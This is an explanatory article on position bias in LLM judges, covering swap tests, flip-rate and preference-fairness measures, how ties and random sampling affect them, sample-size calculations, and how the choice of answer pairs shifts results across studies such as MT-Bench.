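# Position bias of LLM judges across model sizes

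## How an LLM compares two answers and how a swap test works

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the output of other language models. It can grade text such as a travel blog post or a piece of advice, which a program can't check against an answer key and which human graders are slow and expensive to evaluate. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it.

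An LLM judge sees the two answers in a particular order, and its verdict often changes when that order is reversed. *Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour one position. A swap test checks for this bias by having the same judge compare the same pair twice, in opposite orders. If its verdict about the answers changes, the pair has flipped, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. It is an open question whether larger models have lower flip rates than small ones, and under what conditions.

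### The prompt and its uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a pairwise prompt that later studies of judges have reused. It tells the judge to be impartial, compare two AI assistants' responses to a question on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and write a short explanation before giving a verdict: A if assistant A is better, B if assistant B is better, or C for a tie. The question comes after these instructions, followed by assistant A's answer and then assistant B's. The judge puts the final letter in double square brackets so that a script can find it, and a reply in the wrong format counts as an error.

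The letters refer to positions, so the answer shown first is always Assistant A, no matter which model wrote it. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid position bias, so a judge that prefers a different answer after the swap does so despite that instruction.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2024) distinguishes a three-option mode like this one from a two-option mode without a tie. With only two options, a judge that finds no difference between the answers still has to output a letter, so its choice depends on something other than quality.

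People use such verdicts to rank models. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced alongside the prompt, has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths, and win rates are calculated from the judge's verdicts on the models' answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench among the benchmarks that adopted LLM judges. If a judge favours the answer shown first and one model's answers are always shown first, that model's win rate will be inflated.

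Verdicts also serve as training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs many labels recording which of two responses a person preferred. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had a language model supply the labels instead, at less than a tenth of the cost by their estimate. Their prompt ends with a cue such as "Preferred Response=", and they read off the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). They do this in both orders and average the results. Suppose the model gives the first slot 0.8 in one order and 0.7 in the other. The answer shown first in the first run then gets 0.8 and 0.3, an average of 0.55. This average shows almost no preference, although the model looked fairly confident in each run.

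A reward model learns to predict these labels and then scores the model being trained, so position bias in the labels can carry over into the reward unless it is averaged out. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes schemes that reward a verdict both for being correct and for staying the same when the answers are swapped.

### One pair in both orders

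Zheng and colleagues print one case in full. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, each answered a question about business etiquette norms in Japan with a list of seven points. Both lists cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. One adds dress code and a few phrases of Japanese, and the other adds conduct in meetings and indirect communication. GPT-4 was the judge.

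When the dress-code list came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and organised, and said the other list lacked the topics of dress code and language. When the meetings list came first, GPT-4 called that list more detailed, citing forms of address, eye contact and communication style, and said the dress-code list had less depth. Both times, GPT-4 cited points found only in the first list and ignored those found only in the second. Each explanation seems sensible on its own, so reading a single run would not reveal the problem.

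The first slot won both runs, which is one of nine possible results when the judge may declare a tie. In the table, answer X is in slot A for the first run and answer Y is in slot A for the second. The table follows the classification of Shi and colleagues.

| Verdict with X first, then with Y first | Outcome | Flip? | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | X wins twice | No | None |
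| B, then A | Y wins twice | No | None |
| A, then A | The first position wins twice | Yes | First |
| B, then B | The second position wins twice | Yes | Second |
| A in one order, tie in the other | The first-shown answer wins once | Yes | First |
| B in one order, tie in the other | The second-shown answer wins once | Yes | Second |
| Tie, then tie | Tie in both orders | No | None |

The letters in a swap test are easy to misread because A and B mark the answers' positions, which are reversed in the second run. A judge has to change its letter to pick the same answer both times, so repeating the letter means it picked a different answer.

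Researchers also treat flips differently. Zheng and colleagues award a win only if an answer wins in both orders, and count every inconsistent result as a tie. This rule is cautious for a leaderboard, but it makes a judge that flips on half its pairs look the same as one that rates half its pairs as ties. *BayesJudge* (2026) separately counts pairs where the judge picks the first position in both orders and pairs where it picks the second in both, and labels other irregular patterns "inconsistent". Two published flip rates are therefore comparable only if both treat a tie in just one order the same way. A single swap cannot separate position bias from chance, because a judge may also contradict itself when the identical prompt runs again.

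### Size, tuning and reasoning

Model size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. For an open model, this number is public and often part of the name. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, has about 8 billion parameters. Developers of closed models often keep the number private, as Shi and colleagues note, which leaves only price or product tier as a rough stand-in. A larger model can have a lower price. In April 2026, Norman and colleagues recorded list prices of $0.15 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B and $0.20 for Qwen3-8B, which has roughly a fifteenth of the parameters.

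A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts because it divides part of its network into many blocks, called experts, and routes each token through only a few of them. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. A model with 200 billion total and 20 billion active parameters could reasonably be compared with a conventional model of either size, so a comparison has to state which count it uses.

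*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes instruction tuning as fine-tuning a pretrained model on tasks written in natural language. This teaches the model to follow requests, which for a judge includes ending with a readable letter for its verdict. In reasoning mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls models that do this "thinking models". The MT-Bench prompt asks for a short explanation, which is a much shorter form of such reasoning.

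### Why order could change a verdict

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues suspected that the training data and the models' left-to-right design caused position bias, but they left the question to others. Later work has confirmed part of this.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers with causal attention. Attention lets each token use information from other tokens, and "causal" means that it can use only those before it. The model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Position encoding adds another asymmetry because it includes the tokens' positions, or the distances between them, in the attention calculation.

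*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of a transformer depend on token order. Feed-forward layers, normalisation steps and the projections that feed attention treat a token the same way wherever it appears. Only the causal mask and the position encoding depend on order. The researchers changed the mask so that the two answers could attend to each other, and assigned positions by a computed importance score instead of prompt order. They proved that the altered model represents the input identically whichever answer comes first.

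The proof establishes that order enters the computation by these two routes, but not how a trained model uses that information or whether it favours the first answer or the second. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that causal attention favours distant text and that rotary encoding, the most popular kind of position encoding, favours nearby text. They support this with document-retrieval experiments.

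Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out the mathematics of that competition. With a causal mask and no position encoding, they prove, influence concentrates on the very first token of the input as the layers pile up. An encoding that penalises distance pulls the other way. For a penalty of strength $m$ per token of distance and a depth of $t$ layers, the most influential token lies at a distance of about

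$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}.$$

Adding layers shifts weight towards the beginning. With $m = 0.1$, the peak is 19 tokens back with two layers and about 95 tokens back with ten. Small attention-only networks trained on data without positional bias showed the same pattern.

Larger models usually have more layers, so the theory taken alone predicts a stronger pull towards early text in a larger judge. But the networks it describes differ from real judges because they lack residual connections, the shortcuts by which each layer adds its result to its input. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes these connections and finds that the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable. At finite depth, influence is often U-shaped, high at the start and the end. The first token of a judge's prompt also belongs to the instructions,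 and both answers come well after it, so a pull towards that token need not favour the first answer. The same caution applies to attention sinks, the heavy attention that models give to opening tokens whatever they mean, which *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) lists among the causes of position bias.

Some experiments also support training data as a cause of position bias. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) compared models on a list-recall task. A recurrent network that works left to right strongly favoured early items, while T5, which reads its whole input in both directions, showed no such preference after training on the same task. By contrast, the tendency to favour recent items matched the retrieval demands in the training data. Wu and colleagues likewise found a U-shaped pattern only when their training data favoured the first and last positions. These findings concern recall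 and retrieval. It is still a hypothesis that an actual judge's training data has a similar slant and that this slant affects its verdicts.

A model may favour an answer for its label as well as its position. In multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes most of the bias to a preference for certain option letters, and a smaller, less regular part to position. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes how much the underlying experiment proves. With rare symbols instead of A to D, models still favoured some symbols, and the bias changed unpredictably. In a pairwise prompt, the first answer is still labelled A after a swap, so an ordinary swap test cannot separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. Separating them requires changing the labels as well, as Zheng and colleagues did in a variant of their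 test.

A very large judge still reads left to right, encodes positions and answers in letters, so scale removes none of these possible causes of position bias. Size may still help if it makes the content of the answers matter more relative to their order. In a simplified model, let $d$ be the judge's estimate of X's quality advantage over Y, and $b$ a bonus for being shown first. X wins the first run if $d + b$ is positive, and the second run if $d - b$ is positive. The verdict flips whenever $|d|$ is smaller than $|b|$. A more capable judge might have a smaller $|b|$, or it might respond more strongly to real differences in quality and so have a larger $|d|$. The second improvement doesn't help when the two answers are equally good.

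### What the extra money might buy

A small judge is cheaper to run than a large one. Norman and colleagues list a price of $0.15 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and $5.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about 33 times as much. A swap test can check whether the more expensive model is also more likely to give the same verdict when the order of the two answers is reversed.

In an experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B flipped on 32.0% of pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, while models from the developer MiniMax flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across the eight judges tested, higher accuracy was strongly correlated with fewer flips (−0.957), although MiniMax-M2.7 still flipped on about one pair in seven despite its high accuracy. The paper treats this correlation as an association rather than a mechanism because it comes from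 one dataset and one panel of models. Qwen3-1.7B and the MiniMax models also come from different developers and were trained differently, so the gap between them can't be attributed to parameter count alone.

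## Measuring flips, preference for one position, and random variation

Researchers summarise a swap test in several ways, and the choice of summary can decide which of two judges looks better. For example, one judge may change its verdict often without favouring either position overall, while another may change it rarely but always in favour of the answer shown first. Some of each judge's flips are also due to chance, and only repeated runs can separate these out.

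### Counting flips

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score pairs of answers from 1 to 10, and converted the scores into a win, tie or loss. Their *conflict rate* is the flip rate under another name:

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[r_i \neq r_i']$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_i'$ are the results for the answers in pair $i$ before and after the swap. For answers by Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions, the rate was 46.3% (37 pairs) with GPT-4 as the judge and 82.5% (66 pairs) with ChatGPT as the judge.

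*Position consistency*, the measure that Shi and colleagues use, is one minus the flip rate, calculated over valid evaluations only. It can therefore be misleading when a judge often fails to give a readable verdict. On DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks, Gemini-1.5-flash had the highest position consistency of their 15 judges, at 0.92, but 96% of its judgments had failed. Shi and colleagues mark the figure as invalid. Readers need the error rate as well as the consistency figure to spot such cases.

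A narrower measure, "same position preferred", counts only pairs on which the judge picks the same position in both orders. If the judge can't declare a tie, every flip is of this kind, so the measure equals the flip rate.

### Which position gains from the flips

Suppose a judge without a tie option compares $n$ pairs in both orders. On $f$ of them it picks the first slot twice, and on $s$ it picks the second slot twice. Each remaining pair contributes one verdict for each slot, so the share of all verdicts that go to the first-shown answer is

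$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{(n-f-s)+2f}{2n} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{f-s}{2n}.$$

The net position preference, $|P(\text{first})-0.5|$, is therefore $|f-s|/2n$. It cannot exceed half the flip rate, and it is zero when there are equally many flips in each direction.

Shi and colleagues designed their *preference fairness* score to improve on two older measures. One divides the flips towards each position by the number of pairs. The other divides them by the number of flips, so a judge that flips once in a thousand pairs, towards the first answer, looks completely one-sided. Their raw score multiplies each count by its share of the flips and takes the difference:

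$$s\cdot\frac{s}{f+s} - f\cdot\frac{f}{f+s} = \frac{s^2-f^2}{s+f} = s-f$$

The formula thus reduces to a difference between two counts. Rescaled to range from −1, when every pair flips towards the first position, to +1, when every pair flips towards the second, it becomes $(s-f)/n$. Without ties, this is twice the net position preference, with a sign to show the direction.

The table compares two invented judges on 100 pairs each.

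| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 70 | 85 |
| First position wins twice | 15 | 15 |
| Second position wins twice | 15 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 15% |
| Position consistency | 70% | 85% |
| P(first) | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| Net position preference | 0 | 0.075 |
| Preference fairness | 0 | −0.15 |

Judge 2 has the lower flip rate, but Judge 1 has the smaller net preference for one position. Judge 2 is the better choice for someone who runs every comparison in both orders and discards the flips, because it leaves 85 usable verdicts instead of 70. If a benchmark runs each comparison only once and always shows the same model first, Judge 2 will inflate that model's win rate by 7.5 points on average, while Judge 1's errors will roughly cancel out.

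Real judges can also flip at different rates while having a similar preference for one position. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models judged each other's advice on interpersonal conflicts, in both orders and without a tie option. Mistral-medium flipped on 41.0% of pairs, 11.8% towards the first answer and 29.2% towards the second. Mistral-large, the higher-tier model, flipped a third less often, on 27.5% of pairs, 4.4% towards the first answer and 23.1% towards the second. Its net preference for the second answer was about the same, at 0.094 against 0.087 for mistral-medium.

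Comparing win rates in the two positions, like measuring net preference, misses flips that cancel out. When GPT-4 judged Vicuna-13B against Alpaca-13B in the study by Wang and colleagues, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in either position, although swapping the positions changed four of the 80 verdicts. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's win rate rose from 37.5% in the first position to 90% in the second. This gain of 42 wins equals the number of verdicts that changed, so every flip favoured the second position.

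Flips can also cancel out across tasks. Shi and colleagues measured GPT-4's preference fairness at 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench, so a pooled figure would understate how strongly it favored one position on DevBench.

### How ties change the measures

The measures differ in how they treat a half-flip, meaning a winner in one order and a tie in the other.

| Measure | Effect of allowing ties |
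|---|---|
| Flip rate or conflict rate | A half-flip counts as much as a full reversal |
| Position consistency | Two ties count as consistent, so a judge that always answers "tie" scores 100% |
| Same position preferred | Half-flips drop out, so the figure falls below the flip rate |
| P(first) | The neutral value is below 0.5 if ties stay in the denominator |
| Preference fairness | A half-flip counts as much as two wins for the same position |

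P(first), the share of verdicts in which the first answer wins, is the most problematic measure when judges can declare ties. If an unbiased judge declares a tie in 20% of its verdicts and splits the rest evenly, the first answer wins 40% of the time, so $|P(\text{first})-0.5|$ is 0.1 even though the judge has no preference for either position. In general, the neutral value of P(first) is $(1-t)/2$, where $t$ is the share of ties.

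Counting ties in the denominator can also hide a preference for one position. A judge might pick the same answer in both orders on 90 of 100 pairs, and on the other ten pick the first slot in one order and declare a tie in the other. Of the 200 verdicts, 100 go to the first slot, 90 to the second and 10 are ties. P(first) is exactly 0.5 with ties in the denominator and 100/190, or 0.526, without them. Preference fairness is −0.10, which would correspond to a net preference of 0.05 if there were no ties. A study that allows ties should therefore publish all three counts (first, second, tie) so that readers can calculate whichever version they need.

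A judge can be undecided even when it has no option to declare a tie. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the two probabilities were equal, three of the eight models always returned option A, the one listed first. The researchers excluded these answers because counting them would have made an undecided model look biased towards the first position.

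### Separating bias from chance

Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Suppose a judge without a tie option picks answer X with probability $p_1$ when X comes first and $p_2$ when X comes second, and that its runs are independent. One run in each order will disagree about the winner with probability

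$$D = p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1).$$

Two runs in the same order also disagree sometimes. The probability is $2p_1(1-p_1)$ with X first and $2p_2(1-p_2)$ with X second, so the average repeat disagreement is

$$R = p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2).$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D-R = p_1^2+p_2^2-2p_1p_2 = (p_1-p_2)^2.$$

With $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.6$, for example, the swap disagreement is $0.36+0.06=0.42$ and the repeat disagreement is $0.09+0.24=0.33$. The difference of 0.09 is the square of $p_1-p_2=0.3$. Most of this judge's flips would have happened without any effect of order. An unbiased judge with $p_1=p_2=0.9$ still flips on 18% of pairs, since $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$.

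If ties are allowed, the same argument works with three probabilities in each order, for a win by X, a win by Y and a tie. The difference $D-R$ is then half the sum of the squared changes in those probabilities between the two orders.

Chance does not shift net preference on average. A flip towards the first position has probability $p_1(1-p_2)$ and a flip towards the second has probability $p_2(1-p_1)$. The difference is $p_1-p_2$, so random flips in the two directions cancel out on average. One swap per pair is therefore enough to detect a preference for the same position across many pairs. If Judge 2's flips had been random, the chance of all 15 going the same way would have been about 1 in 16,000. Judge 1's even split proves much less. A judge that picks its preferred answer about 82% of the time, regardless of order, would also flip on 30% of pairs, and so would a perfectly repeatable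 judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires repeated runs.

The repeats should cover both orders. With $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.6$, repeating only the order with X first gives a disagreement rate of 0.18, and swapping the order appears to add 0.24. Repeating only the other order gives 0.48, and swapping appears to make the judge more consistent. Running each order twice, for four calls per pair, avoids this problem. Repeating just one order, chosen at random for each pair, and averaging over many pairs also works and takes fewer calls.

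Lukassen and colleagues use a design close to the cheaper one. They send each original prompt twice and the swapped prompt once, and show the better answer first in half of the items. They define *excess* as the share of verdicts that change after a swap minus the share that change on a repeat. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 15% of its verdicts on a swap and about 9% on a repeat, so its excess was about 6 points. A reader who saw only the swap test would have attributed more than twice as many changes to order.

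Lukassen and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether an excess could be due to chance. If order has no effect, the swapped run is another repeat, so it shouldn't matter which of the two runs is labeled "swapped". The test exchanges the labels at random within each item 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled excess is at least as large as the observed one. Because a statistically significant excess can still be trivial, they call an excess a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 points.

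The excess tends to understate the effect of the swap, because chance can undo a change that the swap caused. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and a cue would change 20. Chance reverses about two of those 20 and changes about eight of the other 80, so the observed total is 26. Subtracting the 10 changes expected by chance leaves an excess of 16 instead of 20.

Squaring also makes small shifts look negligible. If putting X first raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the excess is 1 point, but a benchmark that always shows X first would overstate X's win rate by 5 points compared with the average of both orders. A position effect can therefore be large enough to matter on a close leaderboard even when the excess is near zero.

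Zhao and colleagues deal with chance by running each order several times and comparing every run in one order with every run in the other. This steadies the estimate of each pair's flip rate but doesn't subtract the flips caused by chance. On their measure, the unbiased judge with $p=0.9$ would still have a consistency of about 82%, no matter how many runs it made.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model takes the most likely token each time, removes most of the randomness but changes what the flip rate means. With random sampling, a judge that has a 55% chance of picking X when X is first and a 45% chance when X is second flips about half the time. If it always gave its most likely verdict, it would flip every time. If the probabilities were 90% and 60%, a judge that always gave its most likely verdict would never flip, because X would win in both orders. Flip rates measured at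 different temperatures are therefore hard to compare. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee repeatability. Only 13 of the 20 models that Zhao and colleagues tried at this setting gave the same rating in all their repeats, half of which used a trivially reworded prompt.

*Repetition stability*, the measure of chance that Shi and colleagues use, is the share of runs that give a judge's most frequent verdict, averaged over prompts:

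$$RS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_k c_{jk}}{n_j}$$

Here $c_{jk}$ is the number of times the judge gave verdict $k$ on prompt $j$, out of $n_j$ runs. This measure makes a judge look more consistent than repeat disagreement does, especially with few runs. Shi and colleagues used three runs. With three runs, a judge that picks at random between two options has an expected stability of 0.75, since at least two of the three verdicts must agree. Adding a third option for ties lowers this to about 0.63.

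With three runs and two options, the expected stability (RS) is $1-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks a given option. Two runs therefore disagree with probability $2(1-RS)$, which is 30% for a stability of 0.85. GPT-4's stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench implies about 6% disagreement, well below its 18% flip rate there, so chance explains only a minor part of its flips.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

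*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied repeat disagreement with far more runs per question. It used 29 questions in ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1, and also scored each answer on its own 50 times. The answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

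Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, or one minus repetition stability. It is unrelated to the flips in a swap test. The rate averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but it varied widely across questions. The medians were only 4% and 6%, respectively, while eight questions per judge exceeded 20%. One question reached 56%, which was possible only because the judge could also declare a tie. With two options, at most half the runs can differ from the most common verdict.

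On these averages, a single run departs from the majority verdict one time in seven. The paper interprets this as one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, but two single runs disagree more often than that. For a question with an 86:14 split, the probability that they disagree is $2\times0.86\times0.14$, or 24%.

To measure position bias, Yagubyan counted the questions on which answer A won most of the 50 runs. This happened on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (72%, $p=0.024$) and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini (59%, $p=0.458$). Yagubyan concludes that GPT-4o-mini has a significant preference for the first position and that the strength of the bias depends on the judge.

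Twenty-nine questions are too few to support the second conclusion. The 95% intervals are about 54% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini and about 41% to 74% for GPT-4.1-mini, which overlap widely. The judges differ by four questions. Even if those were the only four on which their majorities differed, two equally biased judges would produce a split this one-sided one time in eight. The difference between the judges is therefore not significant, even though only GPT-4o-mini's result is significant on its own. The 59% for GPT-4.1-mini also counts tied questions against A, and there were at least three of them. Leaving them out raises the figure to at least 65%.

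It is also unclear whether A stands for a position. The paper describes A as the first-presented answer, but also uses it for GPT-4o-mini's answers and reports that the order was random on each run. If the order was random and A meant the first slot, a judge that always preferred the same answer would have chosen A about 25 times in 50. Its flip rate would have been close to 50%, far from the reported medians of 4% and 6%. The numbers make more sense if A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, in which case the 72% would be how often GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answers. Yagubyan acknowledges that such self-preference could explain part of the result.

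The repeat figures are ambiguous in the same way, because runs in random order mix chance with any effect of position. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one question still reached 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small technical variations in OpenAI's service. A perfectly repeatable judge that always picks the first slot would also split 50:50 between the answers if their order was random.

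The study is more useful as a warning about single runs. One run matched the majority of the 50 runs about 87% of the time, and matching it 95% of the time took an average of 11 runs. However, majority voting doesn't remove position bias. If every run uses the same order, adding runs makes the vote more likely to match whatever the judge prefers in that order.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

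A flip rate $q$ from $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For 80 pairs, the number of questions in MT-Bench, a position consistency of 65% has a margin of error of about ±10 points. The four conflicts in 80 pairs that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-4 on Vicuna and Alpaca are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 12%. The 36-point gap they found between GPT-4 and ChatGPT on the harder comparison is far too large to be due to sampling error.

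Current judges are often closer together. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates $q_1$ and $q_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study with separate samples needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[q_1(1-q_1)+q_2(1-q_2)]}{(q_1-q_2)^2}$$

pairs per judge. Telling 20% from 15% takes roughly 900, and telling 30% from 15% takes about 120.

Giving both judges the same pairs can reduce these numbers. Pairs on which both judges flip, or neither does, don't show which judge flips more, so a paired test such as McNemar's uses only the pairs on which exactly one judge flips. The more the judges' flips overlap, the fewer pairs the test uses and the less noise they add. The table shows three ways in which flip rates of 20% and 15% can arise.

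| Overlap | Both flip | Only the 20% judge flips | Only the 15% judge flips | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 3% | 17% | 12% | about 900 |
| Substantial | 12% | 8% | 3% | about 340 |
| Complete | 15% | 5% | 0% | about 150 |

If one judge's flips are unrelated to another's, testing both on the same items does not reduce the sample size needed. Some overlap is likely, though. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and the LLM judges of 2026 tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups' prompt effects. That figure pools several biases, so the overlap for position alone could be smaller.

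All of these calculations assume independent pairs, but benchmarks often reuse questions. Shi and colleagues tested each judge on 2,400 MT-Bench pairs, which matched 30 models' answers to each of 80 questions against Vicuna-13B's answer to the same question. If flips on the same question have a correlation of just 0.1, the 2,400 pairs carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. Intervals should therefore come from resampling whole questions, with all their pairs, instead of individual verdicts.

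Running the same question more times cannot replace testing more questions. Before their main study, Zhao and colleagues tested their judges on three answers to a single dilemma, with ten runs in each order. At the settings they later used in the main study, average consistency was about 80%, and Qwen1.5-32B scored 100%. In the main study, which had 100 dilemmas and answers from 20 models, the average fell to 49.2% and Qwen1.5-32B's score fell to 23.5%.

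## Choosing answer pairs: clear differences and near ties

The choice of pairs can change a flip rate as much as the choice of judge. Using the same prompt, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 flipped on 28 of 80 near ties, pairs whose answers are almost equal in quality, but on only one of 80 pairs in which one answer was usually far better. Comparing two judges' flip rates therefore means little unless both judged the same pairs, and readers also need to know how close in quality the paired answers were.

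### Two answers from the same model

To get near ties for their main test of position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question in MT-Bench twice, at a temperature of 0.7. The two answers differ only because of random sampling, and even people sometimes can't tell which is better. Three judges compared each pair in both orders, using both the default prompt and a "rename" prompt that changes the assistants' names. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 80, with each result.

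| Judge | Prompt | Consistent | Flips towards first | Flips towards second | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | default | 19 (23.8%) | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude-v1 | rename | 45 (56.2%) | 9 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 37 (46.2%) | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | rename | 41 (51.2%) | 31 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | default | 52 (65.0%) | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | rename | 53 (66.2%) | 23 | 4 | 0 |

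With the default prompt, GPT-4 was consistent on 15 more pairs than GPT-3.5. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 4 to 34 percentage points, so GPT-4 is probably more consistent, but how much more is uncertain. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, so this result compares stronger and weaker judges rather than larger and smaller ones.

Renaming the assistants more than doubled Claude-v1's consistency, and its remaining flips mostly favoured the second answer instead of the first. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The number of pairs that GPT-4 judged consistently changed by one.

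Zheng and colleagues also tried two other prompts. With a "short" prompt, which left out the warning against position bias and the request for an explanation, GPT-4 was consistent on only two fewer pairs. With a "score" prompt, which asked for a score for each answer instead of a winner, GPT-4's consistency fell to 51.2% and GPT-3.5's rose to 55.0%. Whether GPT-4 flips less than GPT-3.5 on near ties therefore depends on the prompt.

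### Answers from different models

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues kept the default prompt and GPT-4 as the judge but changed the pairs, comparing GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models.

| GPT-3.5 against | Consistent | Flips towards first | Flips towards second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

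When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a base model without instruction tuning, it changed its verdict on only one pair after the answers were swapped. With GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which perform similarly, it changed its verdict on 26 pairs, almost as many as when both answers came from GPT-3.5.

Consistency also varied with the type of question. It was 86% on both maths and coding, but only 44% on science, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Zheng and colleagues don't name the judge behind these figures. The percentages are all even, which suggests about 50 comparisons per category and a margin of error of 10 to 14 points, far less than the 50-point gap between coding and the humanities. That gap may arise because a maths or coding answer can be plainly right or wrong, while two essays may both be good.

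Wang and colleagues measured conflict rates on questions from an earlier benchmark for Vicuna, and their results show how easily the choice of answer pairs can hide a difference between judges.

| Judge | Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B against Alpaca-13B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.3% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | 82.5% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 flipped on the closer pairs (37 of 80) almost as often as ChatGPT did on the clearer ones (42 of 80). Someone who tested GPT-4 only on the closer pairs and ChatGPT only on the clearer ones would find no significant difference between them. When both models judged the same pairs, ChatGPT flipped 1.8 times as often as GPT-4 on the closer pairs and 10.5 times as often on the clearer ones.

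People also struggled to choose between the Vicuna and ChatGPT answers. Three of the researchers labelled each pair as a win, a tie or a loss, and each matched the majority label only 69% to 76% of the time, even though their own vote counted towards it.

Model names are still a poor guide to how close two models' answers are. In Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench tests, GPT-4 scored answers one at a time and gave GPT-3.5 an average of 7.94 out of 10, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and Alpaca-13B 4.53. By that measure, Vicuna is about as far from GPT-3.5 as from Alpaca. The conflict rates came from different questions, but these averages would not have predicted that one pairing's rate would be nine times the other's.

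Differences in prompts make it even harder to compare studies. GPT-4 flipped on 26% of the GPT-3.5 and Vicuna pairs in one study and on 46% of the ChatGPT and Vicuna pairs in the other, but the studies used different questions and a different output order. Wang and colleagues asked for two scores before an explanation, so the explanation could not inform the scores. When they asked ChatGPT directly which answer was better, its conflict rate fell from 82.5% to 50.0%. When they kept the scores but asked for the explanation first, and averaged three runs, the rate fell to 35.0%, below GPT-4's rate with the original prompt.

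Wang and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference between GPT-4's two scores. GPT-4 often flipped when the scores were at most one point apart, and its verdicts were fairly stable when the gap was three points or more. This analysis is partly circular, because the same scores determine both the gap and the verdict. Suppose GPT-4 adds one point to whichever answer comes first. Two answers that both deserve 8 then score 9 and 8 in either order, so the verdict flips, while a pair that deserves 9 and 5 keeps its winner. The grouping suggests that the position effect rarely exceeds two or three points, but it can't show that answers with similar scores were similar in quality.

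### A quality gap computed from the judges' own verdicts

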